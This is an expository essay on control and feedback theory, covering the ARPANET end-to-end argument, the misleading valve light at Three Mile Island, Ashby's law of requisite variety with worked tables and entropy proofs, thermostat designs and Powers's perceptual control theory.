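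Computer engineers later found that confirming a message's delivery was not enough to confirm that it had been acted on. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. These acknowledgements were of little use to programs on the network, because the receiving computer might fail after the message arrived but before acting on it. The sender needed the program at the far end to report whether it had carried out the request, because only that program could supply this information.

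Saltzer and colleagues also describe a fault at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A network there checked the data on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, and programmers assumed that this made it reliable. One gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied, so a file could be corrupted and still pass the check on every hop. Over time, many of an operating system's source files passed through this gateway repeatedly. The fault corrupted some of them, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printed listings. For a file transfer, they recommend that the receiving computer read the stored copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the data change), and return it for comparison with the original.

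The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated a much more serious case, at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened correctly when pressure rose but failed to close when it fell. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was open. The reactor lost cooling water through the valve for more than two hours.

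The same valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and according to the commission, the light was added after that incident. Whoever chose the light had seen the need for a report, but connected the light to the order instead of the valve. An operator who already knew that the order had gone out got no further information about the valve from the light, just like the passenger whose elevator door opens on the order alone.

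| What the report shows | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The order went out | Valve light at Three Mile Island | The valve may not have moved |
| The order arrived | ARPANET acknowledgement | The program may not have acted |
| The recipient understood the order | Naval repetition | The sailor may not carry it out |
| The action took place | Telltale on a railway switch | The order may have been a mistake |

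After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, called for plants to show the position of such valves in the control room, as its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, evaluated one way of doing this, which is to fix acoustic sensors to the outside of the valve or to the pipe beside it. An open valve with steam passing through it makes far more noise than a tightly shut one. Such a sensor can fail too, but its reading depends on the valve itself.

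### Late and missing reports

A true report about the right thing may still come too late. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The commission found that the computer that printed the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments also went off their scales. An instrument at the end of its scale gives the same reading for every value beyond it, so operators can no longer use it to tell a bad state from a much worse one.

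If no report comes, the sender cannot tell whether the machine has crashed or the acknowledgement has been lost or long delayed, as Saltzer and colleagues point out. If the sender repeats the order, the machine may carry it out twice. This does no harm when a passenger calls an elevator again, but a gun ordered to turn ten degrees further left would turn twenty. The receiving program therefore has to recognise the repeated request as a duplicate.

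A report can get lost just as an order can, but a designer can avoid an endless series of reports confirming other reports. In the elevator, the door stays locked unless the sensor's signal arrives, so if the signal is lost, the passenger has to wait but is not exposed to the shaft. This solution requires a safe state to wait in, which an aircraft in flight, for example, does not have.

### From obedience to learning

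The most damaging order at Three Mile Island was one that the machinery carried out. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. The operators had learned to keep the water in one vessel, the pressurizer, at a set level, and they feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor's core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

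A perfect signal of compliance would have confirmed that the flow had fallen as ordered. It could not have shown that the order was a mistake, because compliance is measured against the order. To judge the order itself, the operators needed a report on the outcome they cared about, which was whether water covered the core.

Wiener's account of feedback goes beyond compliance with an order. Besides the feedback that corrects a single movement, he describes "policy-feedback", which he regards as a form of learning because the results of past actions change the general method of acting. An animal in a maze must register whether its whole plan of running led to food or to electric shocks, and change the plan if it failed. A steer that has touched an electric fence once or twice avoids it on sight, so a thin wire can replace a heavy fence.

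His mechanical example is a telephone exchange. Most exchanges used as much equipment to connect a caller with someone he rang several times a day as with someone he might never ring. Philips, in the Netherlands, had built one that recorded past calls and connected subscribers more quickly to the numbers they used most.

The same method would work for the elevator. Suppose that of 10,000 calls, 1,000 come in the morning rush and account for 80 of the 100 delays. Someone who knows this pattern and the time of day has an average uncertainty of 0.061 bits about the car instead of 0.081. The record removes only a quarter of the uncertainty, far less than the sensor does, and the door still needs its lock. But the building's manager can use the record to make delays rarer, perhaps by keeping a second car at the ground floor until ten o'clock.

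Policy-feedback needs a channel as well. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There, too, the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the level in the pressurizer was rising. The plant was running at only 9% power, the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. According to the commission, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC gave the companies that ran such plants any advice about what operators should do.

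## Ashby's table game: the law of requisite variety

A controller needs a suitable action for each report he receives, however good the reports are. A helmsman who sees a rock in time will still hit it if his rudder is jammed. Ashby worked out how many different actions a regulator needs to deal with a given number of disturbances. He began by asking his readers to set regulation aside and consider a game between two players with a printed table in front of them.

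### The game

Player D picks a row. Player R sees D's choice, then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. He could also get *b* or *c* every time, so he has complete control of the outcome. He has less control on Ashby's second table.

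| D's move | α | β | γ | δ | Answers that give R an *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a | a | γ or δ |
| 2 | a | d | a | d | α or γ |
| 3 | d | a | a | a | β, γ or δ |
| 4 | d | b | a | b | γ only |
| 5 | d | a | b | d | β only |

R can still always get an *a*, but he cannot get a *b* when D plays 2 or 3, and he can never get a *c* because the table doesn't contain one. Getting an *a* has become easier. Column γ gives an *a* against each of D's first four moves, so R only has to watch for move 5, which he answers with β. If D never played 5, R could play γ every time without looking at D's move.

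Ashby wanted a general statement about games in which R has to take D's move into account, so he added the condition that no outcome may appear twice in the same column. Any change in D's move then changes the outcome unless R changes his move too. Ashby's third table meets this condition. The last column gives a set of replies that leaves R with as few different outcomes as the table allows.

| D's move | α | β | γ | R's best answer |
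|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ |
| 2 | k | e | f | α |
| 3 | m | k | a | β |
| 4 | b | b | b | α |
| 5 | c | q | c | α |
| 6 | h | h | m | α |
| 7 | j | d | d | α |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ |

R now has to fix one answer to each of D's nine moves, and he wants as few different outcomes as possible. Suppose he tries to get a *k* every time. He finds one in column γ for row 1, in column α for row 2 and in column β for row 3. Each column contains only one *k*, so he has to accept a different letter in row 4.

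The same reasoning applies to every letter. Each appears at most once in a column, and therefore at most three times in the table, so it can serve for at most three rows. To cover nine rows, R needs at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In a table with r rows and c columns, n outcomes can cover at most nc rows, and so

n ≥ r/c

This is the law of requisite variety. In logarithms it becomes

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

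where V(R) is the variety of R's moves. Nine disturbances have a variety of 3.17 bits and three responses have 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits must remain in the outcome, which is the same three outcomes as before. If D's variety is fixed, R can lower this minimum only by having more moves. In Ashby's phrase, "only variety can destroy variety".

R may be unable to reach the minimum. In the third table, rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 have no letters in common, so he cannot get below five outcomes. He can reach five by aiming for *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*. He could reach three if the table were three copies of the first one, with the letters *a* to *c* in the top three rows, *d* to *f* in the next three and *g* to *i* in the last three. Ashby was aware of this gap, and his proof assumes that the letters fall as favourably for R as the condition allows.

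### The same limit in terms of entropy

Counting rows treats a gust that comes once a year like one that comes every minute. Ashby therefore gave a second proof that uses Shannon's entropy and covers disturbances that never stop. The condition on the columns becomes

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

This means that someone who knows R's move is at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. The rest is algebra:

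1. We can split the joint entropy H(D,R) in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the condition, H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R). Putting it in the place of H(D|R) gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. The right-hand side is now the joint entropy H(R,E), which cannot be greater than H(R) + H(E). So H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).
4. Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

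H(R|D) is the uncertainty about R's move that remains for someone who knows D's. If R always answers the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero and the minimum is H(D) − H(R), as in the version with varieties. If R sometimes guesses, H(R|D) is positive and the minimum rises.

The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information I(D;R), so we can also write the last line as

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

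A regulator R can therefore lower the entropy of the outcome by at most the number of bits its actions carry about the disturbance. Ashby says that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. This limit is the most exact form of the claim that control requires communication.

A dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3, shows the difference between having many actions and having information. The dial starts at 0, and moving forward from 3 brings it back to 0. D turns it forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places, all equally likely. R then turns it forward by 0 to 3 places, trying to leave it in a predictable position.

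| What R does | H(R) | I(D;R) | H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same move | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Picks a move at random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Sees only whether D moved at least two places | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sees D's move exactly | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

When R sees only part of D's move, R adds two places whenever D has moved two or three, so the dial always ends at 0 or 1. A player who picks at random has as much variety as one who sees everything, but does no better than a player with a single move, because the random choices don't depend on D's.

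### What the system absorbs by itself

If R plays α every time on the second table, D's five moves produce only three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *d*. The table has absorbed some of D's variety without R's help. Ashby extended the law to cover this. If an outcome may appear up to k times in a column, it can serve for up to kc rows, so

V(E) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R)

In the second table, *a* appears four times in column γ, so k is 4. One of R's moves can therefore deal with at most four of D's five moves. Two may be enough for all five, and here R succeeds with γ and β. If D's moves are equally likely, their entropy is 2.32 bits. R needs to know only whether D has played 5, which takes 0.72 bits. R can do without the other 1.6 bits because γ produces *a* against each of D's other four moves.

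In the entropy version, Ashby relaxes the condition to H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, where K is the number of bits that the system absorbs. The limit is then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − I(D;R)

The tortoise's shell belongs in K, as does the insulation around a water-bath. An engineer can estimate how much disturbance gets past the insulation by keeping the regulator fixed and recording how much the outcome varies. Suppose the temperature of a bath varies by 3 bits at any fixed setting of the heater, and by 1 bit when the regulator controls the heater. The regulator's actions must then carry at least 2 bits of information about the heat and cold reaching the bath. Ashby's comparison of the two water-baths lacks this figure. The calculation doesn't explain how a thermostat could get that information from the water alone.

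People often quote the law in a stronger form, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), object that this version leaves out K. Ashby's second table proves them right, since R has only two moves against five and still holds the outcome at *a*.

Their example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with just two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. It copes with a complex environment because blind movement is normally enough to bring it somewhere favourable. This case is less decisive than the table because the bacterium chooses repeatedly, and ten choices between two actions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Whether its variety is small depends on the period over which one counts.

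### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby found the law while studying regulation in biology, and realised only afterwards that Shannon had proved something similar about noisy messages. He wrote a separate paper on the connection, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted in 1991).

Shannon's Theorem 10 concerns a noisy line and an observer who sees both what is sent and what arrives. The observer sends corrections to the receiver over a second channel. He can remove all but a tiny fraction of the errors if, and only if, the capacity of this channel is at least equal to the uncertainty that the noise leaves about the message. On the telegraph line with 1% of its symbols wrong, 0.081 bits of uncertainty remained about each symbol. At 1,000 symbols a second, the correction channel would have to carry at least 81 bits a second.

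In Ashby's comparison, the noise corresponds to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. The message has zero entropy, because the owner of a water-bath wants the same temperature to "arrive" at every moment.

Shannon's theorem is stronger than Ashby's law because it guarantees that enough capacity will correct the errors, given a suitable code. Such codes generally work on long blocks of symbols, so the receiver has to wait for the corrections. A regulator often has to act at once, and its actions may not be able to produce the outcome it needs. Ashby's law therefore gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for regulation.

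Ashby used the law to explain why the higher animals expose themselves to more variety than they immediately need, even though avoiding it might seem better for survival. They have sensitive skins and responsive nervous systems, and many have an instinct to play and explore. Ashby argues that variety reaches an animal by two routes. Some threatens its survival directly, and the animal has to block it. The rest reaches the nervous system as information that the animal can use to block those threats, so it benefits from taking in as much as its nervous system can use.

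### An insect, a ship and a general

In several exercises, Ashby has readers compare the rate at which disturbances arrive with the rate at which a regulator can take in information or act.

An insect's optic nerve has 100 fibres, each carrying up to 20 bits a second, for a total of 2,000. The insect faces ten independent dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second. Identifying which are present takes at most 10 bits a second, or 0.8 bits if each danger is present 1% of the time. The nerve has far more capacity than the insect needs to detect the dangers. But the insect also needs a way to escape each one, which better eyesight would not provide.

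In the second exercise, the bridge of a ship can order one of nine speeds by telegraph, at most once every five seconds, and the helmsman can put the rudder in one of fifty positions every second. Together the two controls have a capacity of

(log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50 = 0.63 + 5.64 = 6.3 bits a second

Experience has shown that these controls are normally sufficient, so Ashby infers that the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship cannot normally amount to more than about 6.3 bits a second. This figure excludes disturbances the ship absorbs by itself, such as the many waves a well-built hull rides out without any movement of the wheel.

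The third exercise concerns a general who faces an army of ten divisions. Each can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day (some digital copies of the book print 10⁶ as 106), so the army as a whole has ten million. The general has ten signallers, each of whom sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter:

10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day

This is less than 6% of what he would need to counter every manoeuvre. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day, so even if he knew everything, he could pass on less than 4% of the responses he needed. A regulator has to receive information and act on it, and the narrower of the two channels sets the limit. Ashby's examples include a driver whose view is limited by rain on his windscreen and a man whose actions are limited by the loss of an arm.

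The limit applies only to what passes through the general himself. Ashby describes twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may be unable to do this by working the controls in every room, but able to do it by maintaining two thousand air-conditioners. Each air-conditioner responds to the conditions in its own room, so none of that information has to go through the men. A general can similarly let his division commanders respond to what they see. His army as a whole still needs enough capacity to match the enemy's, but he does not need it personally.

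### How a regulator gives someone else control

On the first table, R can produce *a*, *b* or *c* whatever D does. If a third person, C, names the letter and R obeys, C has complete control of the outcome. C does not need to know what D has played, or even that D exists. As with the temperature setting on the water-bath, R blocks D's variety from reaching the outcome but lets C's variety through.

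We can use the dial to measure this in bits. Suppose C names one of the four positions, all equally likely, and R sees both C's choice and D's move. If C names 3 and D has turned the dial one place, R turns it two more. The dial always ends where C wants it, so C has no uncertainty about the final position. An outsider who cannot hear C's instructions has 2 bits of uncertainty, and learning D's move would not reduce it.

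So control reduces H(E|C), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the instruction, but it need not reduce the entropy of the outcome itself. Ashby makes a similar point with a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam swings through a wide range of angles, but the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero. Control becomes ordinary regulation if the quantity to be kept constant is the difference between the result and the instruction.

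R needs information about both the disturbance and the instruction. In another exercise, C must impose 20 bits a second on the outcome. D produces 5 bits a second, but the system absorbs 3 of them, so the outcome varies at only 2 bits a second when R stays still. R must therefore receive at least 2 bits a second about D and 20 from C. R's moves must also vary by at least 20 bits a second, because for any given disturbance only they can make the outcome follow C.

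A low H(E|C) does not prove that C is in control. Ashby gives a stuck rudder as an example of a restriction that makes regulation imperfect, yet its position is entirely predictable. Suppose a captain orders one of four equally likely rudder positions.

| The rudder | Uncertainty for an outsider, H(E) | Uncertainty for the captain, H(E\|C) | Information from order to rudder, I(C;E) |
|---|---|---|---|
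| Follows the order | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Is jammed in a known position | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Moves at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The captain is as certain about the jammed rudder as about the working one. The two differ in the last column because the jammed rudder's position does not depend on his order. Control requires both low uncertainty about the result given the order and a high flow of information from the order to the result.

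Even then, the result may be one that nobody wants. In one of Ashby's exercises, a car's back wheels skid to the left or the right, and the driver can turn the steering wheel either way. He recovers if he steers towards the side to which the tail is moving. A driver who always steers the other way has the same information and the same two actions, but he always spins. The two drivers' outcomes are equally predictable and so have the same entropy, just as a bath stuck at boiling point has the same entropy as one held at the right temperature. Ashby assumed throughout his book that outside considerations had already settled which outcomes were acceptable.

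### Is the law trivial?

The law follows from counting the cells of a table, so no experiment could refute it. Ashby wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it with the theorem that four objects can form a square while three cannot. He also admitted that in simple cases it is hardly worth stating. If a press photographer has twenty subjects that each need a different setting for exposure and distance, his camera obviously needs at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law became useful in systems too large for intuition, and he even applied it to a dictator's control over a country.

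Heylighen and Joslyn call the law simple common sense, but also perhaps the most famous principle of cybernetics. Shalizi, though critical of cybernetics as a whole, describes the law in his notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (begun in the 1990s and revised since) as a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences".

The exercise about the general gives Ashby some support, because few people would guess that ten signallers working eight hours a day fall short by a factor of 17. But the answer depends on the figure of a million bits a day for each division, which Ashby simply supplied. A real general would have to find out how many of the enemy's possible movements called for different responses, and he couldn't derive that number from a theorem. He would need experiment, which, as Ashby says, provides the table.

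If a regulator appears to break the law, someone has miscounted the disturbances or the responses, or underestimated K, the amount the system absorbs. The law is therefore a useful check on a calculation, but it is easy to abuse, because anyone free to choose K after seeing the result can make the law fit. The test with the regulator held still prevents this only if the engineer does it beforehand.

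Critics can also object that variety depends on how the observer distinguishes states. Ashby accepted this. In his photographer example, the only distinctions that matter are those that require a different camera setting, so two subjects at the same distance and in the same light count as one, however different they look. Using a finer scale often makes no difference either. Suppose draughts can leave a bath at any of eight whole-degree temperatures, and its owner will accept two of them. The regulator needs at least 8/2 = 4 responses. If the owner measures in tenths of a degree, there are 80 possible temperatures and 20 acceptable ones, so the regulator still needs at least 4 responses.

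The observer cannot remove a disturbance by redefining the system. If a machine is itself unreliable, perhaps because its mains voltage fluctuates, Ashby redraws the boundary so that the fluctuation counts as part of D. He warns that this does not allow for the noise "magically by merely thinking differently about it". D now has more components, and R needs a more complicated set of responses.

A further weakness is that counting responses does not show whether they are useful. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry. He can satisfy whoever comes with the gin and sherry alone, so the whisky adds to the variety of his cellar without helping him serve any of the three.

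Heylighen and Joslyn advise designers to give a system as much internal variety as possible, because the disturbances it might meet are unlimited. The law does not support such general advice, because a new response helps only if it deals with a disturbance that the others do not. A better measure is the size of the smallest set of responses that contains an acceptable answer to every disturbance, which is two for the butler and two for R when he wants an *a* on the second table. A designer needs to know the whole table to find this set, and nobody knows the whole table for an army or a ship at sea. The simple count requires much less knowledge and can still show that a design has too few responses to work.

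## The thermostat: what a regulator can know from its own errors

In the table game, R sees D's move before he replies, but an ordinary thermostat can't detect a disturbance until it has changed the temperature. If someone brings a cold flask to a water-bath, the thermostat detects nothing until the water starts to cool. In a later chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asks how well a regulator can work if it can detect a disturbance only through the harm already done.

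### Routes to the regulator

Under the law of requisite variety, the information a regulator's actions carry about the disturbance limits how well it can control the outcome, whatever route that information takes. Ashby distinguishes three routes. In the table, "system" means whatever lies between the disturbance and the outcome, such as the bath and its contents.

| Route of the information | Example |
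|---|---|
| Disturbance → regulator | A mouse notices a cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike |
| Disturbance → system → regulator | A sensor in the wall of a bath cools before the water does |
| Disturbance → system → outcome → regulator | A thermostat responds to the temperature of the water |

The mouse is a cause-controlled regulator because it reacts to the threat itself. The thermostat is error-controlled, and the link from the outcome back to the regulator is feedback in Wiener's sense. The body's response to thin air is also error-controlled. The number of red cells in the blood rises only after a long shortage of oxygen, not when a person decides to move to the mountains.

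A faster channel can sometimes let a regulator respond early instead of late. Ashby mentions the sheaths that speed up signals along nerve fibres, the sense of smell, and the cable that lets a port prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo.

Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, later worked with Ashby on the difference between the two kinds of control. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a cow that uses both. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby conclude that the error-controlled reflex acts only as a reserve, and they call error control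 "primitive and demonstrably inferior".

This judgement holds for an ideal regulator but is too harsh for most real ones. Cause control needs a sensor for every kind of disturbance and a correct estimate of what each will do. If a draught would cool a bath by 4 degrees but the designer underestimated this effect by a tenth, a sensor in the doorway will make the heater supply only 3.6 degrees. The bath will stay 0.4 degrees too cold for as long as the draught lasts, and the device will not respond to sunlight from the window. Even the cow's response was inexact, since its temperature rose.

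Knowing the cause may not be enough either. Ashby's example is a railway signalman who knows there is fog but cannot see where his trains are.

### Why success cuts off the information

Error control has a weakness of its own, which Ashby presents as a paradox:

1. A regulator can counter a disturbance only if it receives information about it.
2. An error-controlled regulator receives this information only through the outcome.
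3. If the regulator succeeds, the outcome varies less.
4. An outcome that varies less can carry less information, so less reaches the regulator.
5. If the outcome were perfectly constant, no information would reach the regulator, and it could not counter anything.

Ashby concludes that any success must be partial. He says a formal proof is easy but omits it. We can reconstruct it from the first table of his game. To get an *a*, R has to answer move 1 with β and move 2 with α. Suppose R cannot see D's move and must choose his own from the outcome alone. If the outcome is *a* in both cases, he has to make the same move in both, but no column contains two *a*'s. The same reasoning rules out any outcome shared by two disturbances. Each disturbance must therefore lead to a different outcome, so R has achieved no regulation.

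The entropy version takes one line:

H(E) = H(E,R) = H(R) + H(E|R) ≥ H(R) + H(D|R) = H(D,R) ≥ H(D)

The first step holds because the outcome determines R's move, so including the move adds no uncertainty. The first inequality is Ashby's condition on the columns. If the system itself absorbs K bits, the limit becomes H(D) − K, which is no better than the system would do with the regulator held still.

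Ashby explains that thermostats can work despite this argument because outcomes usually lie on a scale, and small errors are harmless. An animal passes through many degrees of thirst before it dies, so it can survive if mild thirst prompts it to drink. Similarly, small errors can give a regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

A proportional thermostat, whose heating is a fixed multiple of the error, shows how this works. Let the multiple, or gain, be 9, and let the draught be strong enough to cool the bath by 4 degrees. If the bath settles e degrees below its target, the heater is supplying 9e degrees, so

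e = 4 − 9e

and e = 0.4. The thermostat has removed nine-tenths of the error. The rest remains for as long as the draught lasts, because the heater, like the motor of the cold gun, works only while there is an error.

Draughts that would cool the bath by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees leave final errors of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 degrees. The five disturbances still produce five different outcomes, as the proof requires, but an owner who reads the temperature to the nearest degree cannot tell them apart. For him, the variety has fallen from log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits to zero. The thermostat works because its sensor has a finer scale than the owner's, reading to a tenth of a degree, and so still distinguishes all five.

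Better regulation also requires a finer sensor. A gain of 99 would reduce the error from 0.4 degrees to 0.04, but the five outcomes would be a hundredth of a degree apart. The old sensor reads in steps of a tenth of a degree, and each step would change the heating by 9.9 degrees, more than twice what the strongest draught requires. Delays also limit the gain. By Wiener's criterion, a bath that responds through three equal lags needs a gain below 8 to be stable, so more than 0.44 degrees of the error would remain.

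### A thermostat that adds up its errors

Another design, called integral control, removes the lasting error. Once a minute the thermostat measures the error and adds half of it to the heater's setting, which otherwise stays constant. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the bath responds fully within the minute.

| Minutes since the draught began to act | Heater's correction | Remaining error |
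|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 0.004 |

The error tends to zero while the correction rises towards the 4 degrees that the draught takes away. A draught of 3 degrees would also end with no error, but the correction would be 3 degrees. So two different disturbances lead to the same final temperature, which Ashby's proof seemed to rule out.

The proof assumes that the regulator's action depends only on the present outcome, but here it also depends on past errors. The errors 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 8, and the final correction is half of that sum. Each error carried information about the draught, and the setting preserves that information after the error has gone. The thermostat can therefore keep opposing the draught when the thermometer no longer shows it. This is the simplest case of the internal model principle in control engineering.

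Ashby's claim holds if we count the whole series of temperatures as the outcome. The 4-degree draught leaves errors of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, while the 3-degree draught leaves 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so different disturbances still produce different records. Anyone who has the record and knows the rule can recover the disturbance by adding the correction to the error in each minute. For the 4-degree draught, 4 + 0, 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 0.5 + 3.5 all equal 4.

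A new disturbance also gets through in full before the thermostat can respond. When someone shuts the door, the heater is still supplying 4 degrees that the bath no longer needs, so the water becomes 4 degrees too warm, then 2, then 1. Accumulating correction can eliminate a lasting error, but it cannot prevent the initial one. This is too late if 4 degrees for one minute would kill the organism or ruin the experiment in the bath.

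### Why lasting disturbances are easier

Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, showed that regulation is closely tied to the mutual information between the regulator and the system that opposes it. He described error-controlled regulators as essentially coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of disturbances, meaning any regularities that make the next disturbance partly predictable from earlier ones. Cause-controlled regulators avoid some of the limitations of error-controlled ones, but their channel capacity matters.

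Conant and Ashby say that regulation by error essentially conserves the information flowing from the disturbance to the outcome, so some variation must remain. Regulation by cause can lose this information before it reaches the outcome and so, in principle, keep the outcome constant.

We can measure the value of a constraint with a draught that cools the bath by 4 degrees when it is on. It is on half the time, so without regulation there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature at any moment. This time the thermostat adds each minute's full error to its setting for the next minute. The bath is then 4 degrees too cold or too warm only when the draught has just changed.

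| Chance that the draught changes in a given minute | Entropy without regulation | Entropy with this thermostat | Lower limit for any error-controlled regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 bit | 0.09 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |

The last column gives the new information the draught produces each minute, which is the uncertainty about whether it will change. Since the disturbances can be recovered from the errors, the errors must contain at least this much information. A steady draught produces very little, so the temperature can be almost constant. When the draught changes half the time, each minute is independent of the last and past errors are useless. The thermostat then makes matters worse, because it corrects for the previous minute's draught. A sensor in the draught could reduce the entropy to zero in all three cases,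 if the heater acted on its signal soon enough.

### Hunting for the right setting

The thermostats above receive the size and direction of each error. Ashby shows that a regulator can manage with only a "good" or "bad" signal. It keeps changing its state at random while the signal is "bad" and stops when the signal turns "good". He calls this "hunt and stick" rather than "trial and error" because there are usually many trials and the important thing is the success at the end. A golfer uses this method when he wanders over a patch of ground until he finds his lost ball.

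Ashby's Homeostat can be understood in the same way. Its switches carried electrical values from a published table of random numbers. A relay let new values through while the machine's state was unacceptable and shut them off when the state became acceptable.

The method is slow. If only one of a heater's eight settings is right and the regulator tries one at random each minute, it will need eight tries on average. Each good-or-bad report carries 0.54 bits, so the search uses about 4.3 bits to make a 3-bit choice. A regulator that kept a record of which settings had failed would need 4.5 tries on average. If the thermometer showed the size of the error, and the regulator had a record of what each setting does, it could identify the right setting from a single reading.

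Random hunting also works only if the disturbance lasts longer than the hunt. But Ashby points out that such regulators are easy to build and that small injuries tend to upset them less, which may be why living things use them so widely.

### Powers and the disturbance that nobody senses

Conant and Ashby thought evolution had favoured control by causes, but William Powers (1926–2013), an American control theorist, built a theory of behaviour on control by errors. In *Living Control Systems* (1989), Powers recalls that he and his colleagues R. K. Clark and R. L. McFarland worked out the basic theory in the 1950s and published it in 1960. They expected psychologists to welcome it, but nearly thirty years later Powers was still trying to persuade them.

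In his foreword to the book, Richard Marken explains the problem Powers wanted to solve. Animals weave webs, build dams and migrate to the same places again and again, although the disturbances they meet are unpredictable and usually undetectable. Repeating the same movements would produce different results each time, so animals get consistent results only by varying their movements to cancel the disturbances.

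Powers argues that an animal controls what it perceives, not what it does. A sensor produces a perceptual signal, and a comparator subtracts it from a reference signal, which represents the perception the animal is trying to produce. The difference drives the animal's actions, and the sensor responds to the combined effect of those actions and any disturbances. A driver in a crosswind can counter the gusts without measuring the wind, because he watches the car's position in the lane and steers to keep his view of it the same.

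In *Gary's demo; controlling perception; REAL control engineering*, a message to an email list about the theory, Powers (1993) discussed a two-handed demonstration by his correspondent Gary Cziko. As one hand writes a name, it disturbs the mirror symmetry between the hands. On Powers's account, a second control system keeps that symmetry by making its output equal and opposite to the disturbance.

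The theory led Powers to the test for the controlled variable, a method for finding out what an animal is controlling. The experimenter guesses a variable, disturbs it gently, and sees whether the animal's actions cancel the effect. Ashby judged his two water-baths in a similar way, but he already knew which variable mattered.

If most disturbances are undetectable, cause control is unavailable for most purposes, and it makes little sense to rank error control below it. In this theory, a control system holds its perception steady, which helps only if the perception is accurate. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, a thermostat set to 37 degrees will hold the reading at 37 and the water at 35. Adding up the errors will not correct this, because the thermostat registers none.

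### Is the disturbance in the signal?

Powers and his correspondents disagreed about whether a perceptual signal carries information about the disturbance. In *Re: Info theory*, Martin Taylor (1992) defended the use of information theory, telling Powers that it could be used to show the structure of Powers's model was correct.

The argument for Powers's side is that the sensor responds to a single quantity, which depends on both the disturbance and the system's own output. A bath at its target temperature may have no draught and no heating, or a 4-degree draught and 4 degrees of heating. Both cases give the same reading, so the thermostat cannot distinguish between them from that reading. The better the control, the less the reading varies with the disturbance. An engineer can also predict every temperature from the rule for adding up errors, without measuring information in bits.

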